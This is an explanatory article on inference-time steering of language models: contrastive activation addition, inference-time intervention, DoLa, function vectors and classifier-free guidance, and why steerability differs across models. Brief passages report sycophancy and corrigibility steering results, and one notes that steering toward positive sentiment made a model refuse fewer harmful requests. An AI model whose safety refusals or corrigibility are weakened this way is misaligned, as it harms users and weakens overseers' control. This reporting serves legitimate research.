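# How training history affects whether a model can be steered at inference time

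## What does it mean to steer a model at inference time?

Steering a model at inference time means changing what a trained model produces without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inference is the process by which the trained model computes an output from an input. A developer can also change a model's behaviour by training it further or writing a different prompt, but steering alters the computation as it runs. Some methods add a vector to the model's internal state, and others combine several of its predictions. With models that generate images or robot movements from random noise, a person can also choose the noise.

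These methods take little compute, but they work well on some models and badly on others. One possible explanation is training history, meaning everything that shaped the weights, including the data, the objective, and the length and order of the training stages.

### Activations, layers and predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back into it; researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer for a given position in the text. After the last layer, the model converts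 the final activation into a raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, so we can add it to the activation.

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise. At each step, it estimates the noise in the current image and removes a little of it, until a picture remains. It learns to do this in training by predicting the noise added to real images.

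### Adding a vector

The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), who hypothesized in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* that the information needed to steer a model is already inside it. They froze the weights of a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and searched for vectors that would each make it write one particular sentence. The vectors recovered their sentences almost perfectly when added in the middle of the model's twelve layers, but mostly failed when added just before the output.

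Perfect recovery of a sentence is limited evidence that the model's weights already encoded it, because a vector found by search can itself store the text. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes earlier experiments with an older type of network, in which a single vector could make the network produce random strings of up to 28 tokens almost without error, although training had hardly prepared it to do so. Still, real sentences were much easier to recover than random strings of similar length, and larger, better-trained networks did better, so the weights also contributed.

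Most later methods derive the vector from examples of a behaviour. The standard one is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from a multiple-choice question, for instance whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The researchers append the answer letter that shows the behaviour, run the text through the model and record the activation at that letter in one chosen layer. They do the same with the opposite answer. Much of what the two activations have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Averaging over many such pairs gives the steering vector, which equals the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. During generation they add it at every position after the prompt:

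h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the strength (also called the multiplier) and h′ is the activation that the next layer receives. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two examples with the behaviour give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). The paired examples without the behaviour give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, v = (3, 1). If a new prompt yields h = (2, 3), adding αv gives (5, 4) when α = 1 and (8, 5) when α = 2.

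The effect on the output depends on the layers above. Suppose they subtract the second entry from the first, and the result is the logit gap, meaning the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Unsteered, the gap is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model gives the behaviour a probability of about 27 per cent. At α = 1 the gap is +1 and the probability is about 73 per cent; at α = 2 the gap is +3 and the probability is about 95 per cent. If the layers above had instead computed the first entry minus three times the second, the same vector would not have changed the output, because it would have added 3 − 3 × 1 = 0 to the gap.

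Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that, of all single vectors, the mean difference moves the "without" activations closest to their "with" partners, as measured by average squared error. It can still miss individual partners. In the example, v takes (1, 2) to (4, 3) when its partner is at (3, 1), and takes (1, 0) to (4, 1) when its partner is at (5, 3), so the two errors point in opposite directions.

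Results on real models are also uneven. In Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction or change) from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of +1, and lowered it to 0.45 with −1. Their vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer with both multipliers, from 0.63 to 0.60 at +1 and to 0.56 at −1.

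The method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) differs mainly in that it acts on individual attention heads, small units within each layer that bring in information from other positions in the text. For every head in LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier meant to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. The method shifts only the most accurate heads, 48 of them in the setting the researchers chose.

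The shift can also use the probe's own direction, but the difference between the means worked better, so the main results use that. On a combined score for truth and informativeness, LLaMA-7B rose from 30.5 to 34.8 per cent with the probe's direction and to 42.3 per cent with the difference between the means. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Li and colleagues also found that probes on LLaMA-7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, which suggests that pretraining had left information in the activations that did not appear in the model's normal output.

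### Combining predictions

Classifier-free guidance leaves the activations alone and works on predictions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised it for image models. At every denoising step the model makes one prediction with the condition, such as a class label or a text prompt, and another with the null condition, an empty input that stands for "no prompt". The next step then uses

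u + γ(c − u)

where u is the prediction under the null condition, c is the prediction with the prompt, and γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 0 the prompt has no influence. At γ = 1 the formula reduces to c, the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 it goes past c and exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w)c − wu, so that γ = 1 + w.) The price is variety: as *Generative Models* (2026) describes the trade, samples match the condition more closely and differ less from one another.

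Ho and Salimans blanked out the condition in a random share of training examples (condition dropout) to obtain a usable u. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to the logits of language models trained without condition dropout.

That text version is a form of guided decoding, which uses a second prediction or a second model to change a text model's next-token probabilities during generation. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), for example, takes the logits of a small chat-tuned model, subtracts the logits of the same small model before tuning, and adds the difference to a large untuned model's logits at every token. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "guided decoding" more narrowly, for methods that score candidate tokens against an explicit objective,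 and lists comparisons between models separately as contrastive decoding.

Choosing the starting noise is another way to steer a diffusion model. The noise is an input, so a person or a second program can select it instead of drawing it at random.

### The stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and few describe them as fully as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The order is this:

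1. Pretraining: next-token prediction on broad data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens.
2. Midtraining: 100 billion further tokens, selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.
3. Long-context extension: 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to prepare the model for long inputs.
4. Supervised fine-tuning: imitation of example responses. When the examples are instructions with good answers, the usual name is instruction tuning.
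5. Preference tuning: training on pairs of better and worse responses.
6. Reinforcement learning: the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well, for instance by passing an automatic check.

The model after stage 3 is the base model, and stages 4 to 6 make up post-training. For the largest Olmo 3 model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The order is not fixed, and one Olmo 3 variant goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Developers may also use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. In image generation, they often use it to get the same picture in fewer denoising steps.

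The Allen Institute also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use them to test the same steering method on one model at many stages of training. Comparing a base model with its chat version is easier, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix, so their base model had already been trained on the kinds of data used in post-training.

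### Measuring whether steering worked

Steerability is how far a method moves behaviour as intended, for a given loss in output quality. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of the shift in behaviour in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses it. For each multiple-choice question, they take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They average this gap over a test set at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line through the averages. The slope is the steerability score. In the two-entry example above, it is exactly 2 because each unit of α widens the gap by 2. A negative slope means the vector moves behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

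An average slope of 2 might come from inputs that all respond alike, or from a test set in which half the inputs have a slope of 5 and half have a slope of −1. In several of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of such inputs and the size of the change in the gap alongside the slope. Comparing slopes between models takes extra care, because the slope also depends on the length of v and the scale of the logits, which may differ between models.

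The slope also doesn't measure how steering affects the quality of the text. In the toy example, the gap grows with α without limit, but in a real model a large α damages the output. When Subramani and colleagues steered a sentence about excellent food towards negative sentiment, one setting produced repetitive text about bitter taste. Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because larger ones degraded the writing. Within that cap, they report no significant loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their figures leave some doubt, because the average probability on the correct answer fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.57 in the worst case, on two-option questions where guessing would give 0.5.

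Damage from steering can look like success, because a model that answers "I have no comment" to every question gets a perfect truthfulness score. Li and colleagues saw more such answers as they raised the steering strength, so they scored informativeness too. They also tracked how far the model's predictions on ordinary text drifted from the original model's.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering, uses a single score to measure both whether steering worked and whether it harmed the response. A language model gives each response three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, addresses the instruction, and is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these grades, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes as three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33.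 Plain prompting scored higher than every steering method that Wu and colleagues tried.

The choice of quality measure also matters. Many steering studies have relied on perplexity, which is low when another model can predict the text well. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency across its experiments, partly because a phrase repeated over and over is very predictable. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. Fluency alone doesn't show that steering worked, however. The paper's instruction-tuned models stayed almost perfectly fluent under steering vectors, but the vectors barely introduced the target concept into the text.

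The arithmetic in all these methods can be done on any network. A network with random weights still has average activations to subtract, and u + γ(c − u) can still be computed when u is a useless prediction. Whether the output changes as intended depends on the weights, just as the vector (3, 1) changed the answer with one set of upper layers and had no effect with another. Which of these methods rely on something the model must first learn in training?

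## How much does the same steering method vary from model to model?

Researchers usually introduce a steering method with results from one or two models, so it is unclear whether the method works on others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three published methods on up to 36 language models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. Each method had looked promising on the few models its developers tried, but on the wider set many models showed no improvement and some got worse.

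### DoLa

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a form of guided decoding in which the second prediction comes from an earlier layer of the same model. Its purpose is to make answers more factual. Its developers assumed that factual knowledge enters the computation gradually in the later layers, so a token that gains a lot of probability on the way up is more likely to be true. For each new token, the method works like this:

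1. Compute the usual next-token probabilities from the last layer.
2. Apply the same final conversion to the activations at several earlier layers, which gives a rough prediction for each. (Researchers call this technique the logit lens.)
3. Pick the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
4. Discard tokens whose final probability is below a fraction α of the top token's. Score each remaining token by log(final probability ÷ earlier probability), and turn the scores back into probabilities.

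Suppose the last layer gives a false answer a probability of 0.5 and the true answer 0.3. If the earlier layer gave them 0.25 and 0.05, dividing the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's gives 2 for the false answer and 6 for the true one, so the contrast favors the true answer. But if the earlier layer gave both answers 0.001, the ratios are 500 and 300, and the contrast leaves the false answer ahead by the same five-to-three odds as before.

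Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and with FACTOR, which measures whether a model prefers the factual continuation of a news text to false ones. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for seven of the ten:

| Model | TruthfulQA, without → with DoLa | FACTOR, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
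| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1, the family on which DoLa's developers had reported results, improved on both tests. The researchers gave DoLa an advantage by trying several layer ranges and values of α for each model and reporting the best results.

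Part of DoLa's original success came from a scoring error. Its developers had skipped the conversion back into probabilities and added up the raw scores of an answer's tokens. Those scores were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and in TruthfulQA the longest answer is sometimes the true one. On a TruthfulQA measure of how much probability the true answers receive, Llama 1 had appeared to rise from 41 to 64 per cent, but with correct scoring it rose only to 52. Da Silva and colleagues then reproduced the error without DoLa, by making every token's score positive, adding a constant and again skipping the conversion. This raised the TruthfulQA accuracy of Llama 2 7B, which DoLa itself had not improved, from 29 to 34 per cent.

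The remaining gain on Llama 1 is sensitive to α. When α is 0, no token is discarded, and TruthfulQA accuracy rises from 25.7 to 31.8 per cent while FACTOR accuracy barely changes, from 58.5 to 58.8. When α is 0.1, the value DoLa's developers used, FACTOR accuracy rises to 62.5 per cent and TruthfulQA accuracy is almost unchanged at 25.5.

No such adjustment made the method work on most of the other models. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of true and false answers from layer to layer and found that both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. This is close to the second case in the example above, where the earlier layer has no information to contrast with. The method fails here because of how the model computes its answer, so choosing a better layer would not help much.

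### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods use a vector in place of the examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with "Kenya", most models continue with "Nairobi". The vector is supposed to produce the same answer when the prompt contains only "Kenya".

To build a function vector, researchers run the model on many prompts with ten examples each and record the average output of every attention head. To find the heads that matter for the task, they give the model prompts with scrambled examples, replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measure how far this restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the recorded averages for the best n heads. At inference time, they multiply it by a strength λ and add it to the activation at one layer.

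A task vector is simpler. It is the whole activation at one layer, taken from a prompt with five examples. Researchers use it to replace the activation at the same layer in a prompt without examples.

Da Silva and colleagues used eleven tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They compared each steered model with its own five-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy when it sees five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which steering recovered at least a given part of that accuracy:

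| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each pair, so the difference between the first two comes from the number of heads and the strength. By default the researchers used between 2 and 64 heads, depending on the size of the model, and a strength of 1. The search went up to 1,024 heads and a strength of 64. It brought two fifths of the pairs that fell short of 90 per cent at the default settings up to at least that level. A study that copied the defaults from one model to the next would have counted the models in those pairs as impossible to steer.

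The number of attention heads the method needs varies widely between models. On the capitals task, GPT-J, one of the models used to develop the method, comes close to its best result with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 shows almost no effect below 128 heads and keeps improving up to 512, half of its 1,024. The method's developers had assumed that a handful of heads carries the task, which is true of GPT-J but not of Mistral.

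Even after the search, 48 per cent of pairs stayed below the 90 per cent mark, and about a quarter did not recover half of the five-shot accuracy. The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because the researchers chose the best combination, from about 2,000 in a 32-layer model, on the same 50 test pairs they report, so some of the successes will be luck. With task vectors, Qwen 2 7B failed on many tasks whichever layer they used, while GPT-J did reasonably well on all of them. Size seems to help, since all seven models with at least 13 billion weights responded decently to task vectors. The task also matters, as translation out of English was hard to induce in many models.

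### Does the concept matter more than the model?

Tan and colleagues had concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, which seems to point the other way. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits, opinions or risky AI behaviour, in two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, which differ in size, architecture and training data. For each dataset, they used 40 per cent of the questions to make the vector, 10 per cent to choose settings and 50 per cent to test it. They then ranked the datasets by steerability score in each model. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.769, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.586.

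A rank correlation compares the order of the datasets, not how strongly a model responds overall. If three datasets score 4, 2 and 1 in one model and 2, 1 and 0.5 in another, the correlation is 1, but every vector has half the effect in the second model. So Tan and colleagues' result is compatible with large differences between models. They also found that vectors that worked on the original prompts were more likely to keep working on the altered ones in Llama (a correlation of 0.891) than in Qwen (0.694).

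The datasets also differ in more than the concept being steered. The vectors worked better when the target answer carried a particular letter, A for some datasets and B for others, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when making the vectors. Some of what the two models share may therefore be a reaction to the question format. Similar rankings also don't rule out training as a cause, because two developers who train on similar web text may well produce models that have learned the same concepts well and the same concepts badly.

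Tan and colleagues acknowledge that two models is a small sample. Later work with more models partly supports their findings. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* covers 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. In all six, steering works better on datasets whose positive and negative examples are more cleanly separated in the activations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82. (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports a similar link.) But the separation is measured in each model's own activations, so it depends on the model as well as the examples.

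The strongest sign that both matter comes from Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark of four steering methods on six models and eight datasets. They set the strength on separate calibration questions and then left it alone. With CAA, the share of questions on which the model gave the target answer changed as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Hallucination, without → with CAA | Refusal, without → with CAA |
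|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58 → 84 | 66 → 78 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 58 → 58 | 68 → 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 → 56 | 74 → 82 |
| Gemma 7B | 72 → 88 | 32 → 54 |

Refusal scores changed by at least 8 points in every model. Hallucination scores changed by 26 points in one model but not at all in a larger model from the same family, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens. However, inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads, raised the larger model's accuracy from 58 to 70 per cent, but left Qwen2.5 at 52. All these accuracies are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests small test sets, so a gap of 4 points may reflect only a couple of questions.

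*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found the same mixed results under stricter controls, which required a vector to outperform random vectors that disturb the model's unrelated predictions by the same amount. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but a vector against toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. None of these three passes held under slightly weaker statistical assumptions.

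The best evidence on how much models differ comes from *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which tested CAA on seven behaviours in four chat models of similar size. Raj chose the layer and strength separately for each model and behaviour, and limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three general tests. On new questions, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.168 in Llama 2 7B and 0.163 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.088 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.081 in Qwen2.5 7B. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect in any of them. Steering therefore had about twice the effect in the first two models as in the last two, even with settings chosen for each model. Some of this difference may reflect the models' starting points, because a model that already gives the intended answer with high probability has little room to move.

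The accuracy lost to steering also varies with model size. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the same automatic method for strengthening selected internal features raised behaviour scores by 0.36 points over a simple prompt on an 8-billion-weight Llama and by 0.46 on the 70-billion version. The smaller model lost 19.9 percentage points of accuracy and the larger one lost 13.5.

Most benchmarks cover too few models or too few tasks to separate the effect of the concept from that of the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, but on only two models. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) covers eight models on a single task, and notes that most earlier work in its area used fewer models. The choice of method complicates the comparison further. *What Can We Actually Steer?*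 (2025) cites earlier findings that function vectors do better on tasks that require precision, while another kind of vector does better at shifting behaviour.

### When the settings or the scoring are to blame

The layer is the easiest setting to get wrong. In Raj's experiments, the best layers were 35 to 52 per cent of the way up in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63 to 70 per cent in Qwen2.5. Someone who used the usual Llama depth of 42 per cent on Qwen2.5 would steer at about layer 11 instead of the best layers, 17 to 19, and might conclude that Qwen is hard to steer.

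Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer method in both of their models because some of the methods had been built for that layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so layer 20 is about three quarters of the way up the smaller model and just under halfway up the larger one. That alone could explain any difference between the two models. Their main finding, which does not depend on comparing the models, is that no activation-based method made either model express the target concept more strongly than a good prompt did without also doing more damage elsewhere.

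Limiting side effects can also make a model look hard to steer. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a common filter that rejects any combination of layer and steering strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without the filter, steering for refusal and hallucination became more effective in the tests, but the side effects on other behaviours often more than doubled.

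Scoring can mislead even when the settings are right. Raj applied the settings chosen on multiple-choice questions to free writing, where another language model graded each response from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction, averaging 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the model was steered towards it or against it, as though any disturbance made the model less accurate. In a few cases, all with Llama 3.1, the steered model never finished its answer.

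Automatic graders also make errors. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic scores with those of three human raters and found too little agreement to rely on the automatic ones. By the human ratings, steering towards factual correction worked in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

### Can training explain the rest?

Da Silva and colleagues looked for causes in the models' training. They first tried to explain the sudden jump in answer probabilities that makes DoLa fail. They suspected midtraining, in which each step changes the weights much less than in the first stage of pretraining. They tested the idea on OLMo, an earlier Allen Institute model and the only one with public checkpoints at the time. The pattern was the same before and after midtraining, and it was already present after 100 billion tokens, less than 4 per cent of the model's training. This is good evidence against midtraining as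 the cause in OLMo, but the test covered only that model and did not address the failures of function vectors and task vectors.

They also speculated that the number of training tokens matters. Their list of training details gives this some support. DoLa clearly improved TruthfulQA accuracy on only two models, Llama 1 7B, which was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and Pythia, which was trained on 300 billion. The others with published figures were trained on at least 2 trillion. But OLMo had developed the unhelpful pattern after training on a third as many tokens as Pythia, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

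Architecture explained even less. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer and head counts, vocabulary, attention type, context length and other features, and found no pattern that separated the models that respond to steering from those that don't. Only Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained by distillation, stood out. In its early layers, the logit lens already gives the top token a probability of almost 1. These results don't establish that distillation makes a model harder to steer, because the researchers did not run DoLa on any Gemma model, and within the Gemma 2 family, function vectors did especially badly on the 27B version.

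Post-training affected the two vector methods differently. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in their base versions, especially when the vector used many heads, while task vectors worked equally well or worse. If post-training simply made models more or less steerable, the results for both methods should have changed in the same direction.

None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because the models differ in data, architecture and optimisation at once. Isolating a cause would require training the same model several times and changing one thing each time, which Da Silva and colleagues lacked the resources to do.

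*Genesis Steering* (2026) compares Tülu 3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but had different post-training. The researchers ranked candidate examples by how likely they were to have been in Tülu's training data, and built steering vectors from the top of the ranking. These vectors steered Tülu better than vectors built from random examples, but they did worse than random ones in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not trained on that data. So a dataset that is good for steering one model can be bad for another, and the match between the examples and the model's training appears to be part of the reason. Because the two models' entire post-training differed, the comparison can't show which part of it made the examples fit.

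## What must a model's internal geometry look like for steering to work?

A steering vector adds the same shift to every activation, so it works best when one shift suits most inputs. The shift also has to change the behaviour without disturbing other concepts. Researchers can measure these conditions from the activations, and several of the measures predict fairly well which behaviours a vector can steer.

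### Agreement in direction

Directional agreement measures how closely the activation differences from individual pairs of examples line up with their average, the steering vector s. For one difference Δ, it is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(Δ, s) = (Δ · s) / (‖Δ‖ ‖s‖)

The dot product Δ · s multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖s‖ is the length of s. The cosine is 1 when Δ and s point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-entry example from earlier, the differences were (2, −1) and (4, 3) and the steering vector was (3, 1). The cosines are 0.71 and 0.95, which average to 0.83.

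Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured agreement in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of all test examples the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent in individual datasets. In datasets with higher agreement, the average effect was larger and fewer examples moved the wrong way. Braun's longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that both rank correlations are statistically significant.

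Differences that point in different directions also partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. Two equally long differences in opposite directions would average to zero. Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio can never be less than 1, and it was about 2 for the datasets that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest.

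This complicates the link between agreement and effect size. A shorter vector tends to get a lower steerability score because each unit of the multiplier is a smaller push. For the same reason, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) warns that unnormalised vectors can make steerability appear to rise or fall with model size. The share of examples that move the wrong way is safer evidence because, for small pushes, a vector's length affects how far an example moves but not in which direction.

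An experiment by Braun and colleagues suggests that raising the agreement among the differences isn't enough to improve steering. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which used a filled-in answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or a combination of these. Instructions and worked examples raised the agreement, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and each moved between 29 and 43 per cent of examples the wrong way. One possible reason is that all the "with" prompts for a behaviour contained the same instruction, so every difference included the effect of reading it. The differences would then agree even if that effect had little to do with how the model answers a plain question.

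### Separability

Separability is how cleanly activations with and without a concept can be told apart along a direction. For CAA, the natural direction is the line through the two averages. Braun projected every activation onto that line and computed the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions with and without the behaviour, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances around them. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ falls to 1. In that case, if both groups are normally distributed, a random activation with the behaviour lies further along the line than a random one without it only 76 per cent of the time.

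Adding the steering vector moves the average "without" activation exactly onto the average "with" activation, however much the two groups overlap. But when they overlap heavily, an activation's position on the line is a poor indicator of whether the behaviour is present, so there is less reason to expect that moving it will change the behaviour. Across the 36 datasets, those with better-separated groups (a higher d′) tended to show larger effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way.

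Braun also tried directions chosen to classify the activations. Even a dataset that was hard to steer showed little or no overlap along these directions. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour cleanly, because Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations and then projected the same 1,000 onto its direction. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary in that many dimensions can almost always split 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

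### Do the measures hold up in other models?

Braun and colleagues tested only one model. In the six-model study mentioned earlier, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai used datasets on personality traits, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

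Unlike d′, this ratio counts the spread in every dimension, not just along the steering line. They computed it at every layer on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Over all six models, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58 per cent of the variance. Directional agreement correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

This correlation could arise if middle layers had both cleaner separation and stronger steering for unrelated reasons, or if some datasets were easier at every layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what was left, then did the same for datasets. The correlation was 0.74 each time. The rank correlation after controlling for dataset was lower, at 0.56, so some extreme cases may be raising the main figure. They did not control for layer and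 dataset together.

The vector's length is a concern here too, because ‖s‖² is the numerator of the ratio. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on the personality datasets the full ratio predicted steerability better than either the numerator or the denominator alone in five of the six models.

### Entanglement and superposition

Agreement and separability describe the target concept alone. A vector can satisfy both and still disturb other concepts, if their directions overlap with its own. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

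Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, so the dot product is a cosine. Adding α units of vᵢ to an activation changes its component along vⱼ by α(vᵢ · vⱼ), which is zero only if vᵢ and vⱼ are perpendicular. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

A space with M dimensions has at most M mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition. The simplest case is three concepts in a plane. If their directions are spaced 120 degrees apart, every pair has a cosine of −0.5, and adding two units of one concept lowers the readings of the other two by one each. The model could instead keep one concept perpendicular to the other two, but those two would then have to share a line, giving them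 an entanglement of 1 and the first concept an entanglement of 0.

Superposition does little harm when concepts rarely occur together, because their overlap seldom causes confusion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) studies superposition in a standard toy model, a small network that must compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is, the more features the network represents. Steering removes the protection that rarity provides, because it adds the steered concept at every position, including those where an overlapping concept is in use.

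The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap among N directions in M dimensions, when N is greater than M:

largest overlap ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, which the even spacing achieves. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43, but the best possible arrangement has a largest overlap of 0.5. Trained networks can be much further from the minimum. In toy transformers with 12 features and 4 dimensions, Li, Chen and colleagues found an average entanglement of about 0.8, and more for features that were rare in training.

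In a large model, the bound is very low, about 0.015 with 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many concepts. Lack of space therefore doesn't force any two concepts to overlap much, so a large overlap between two concepts must come from how the model arranged them. Some overlap may also be inherent in the concepts. Braun gives the example of toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative.

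Steering has side effects in practice. Braun cites earlier work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. *SteeringSafety* found that steering for refusal disturbed social behaviours more than any others at every Qwen model size it tested. It offers superposition as the simplest explanation but doesn't treat it as established, because the theory of how superposed features are arranged still rests on small toy models.

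Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the role of superposition using artificial activations, for which they knew the true direction of every feature. They included up to 100 times as many features as dimensions and chose one feature as the target. How well the steering vector recovered the target's direction correlated strongly with the signal-to-noise ratio (rank correlation 0.91) but not with the largest overlap between features (−0.01).

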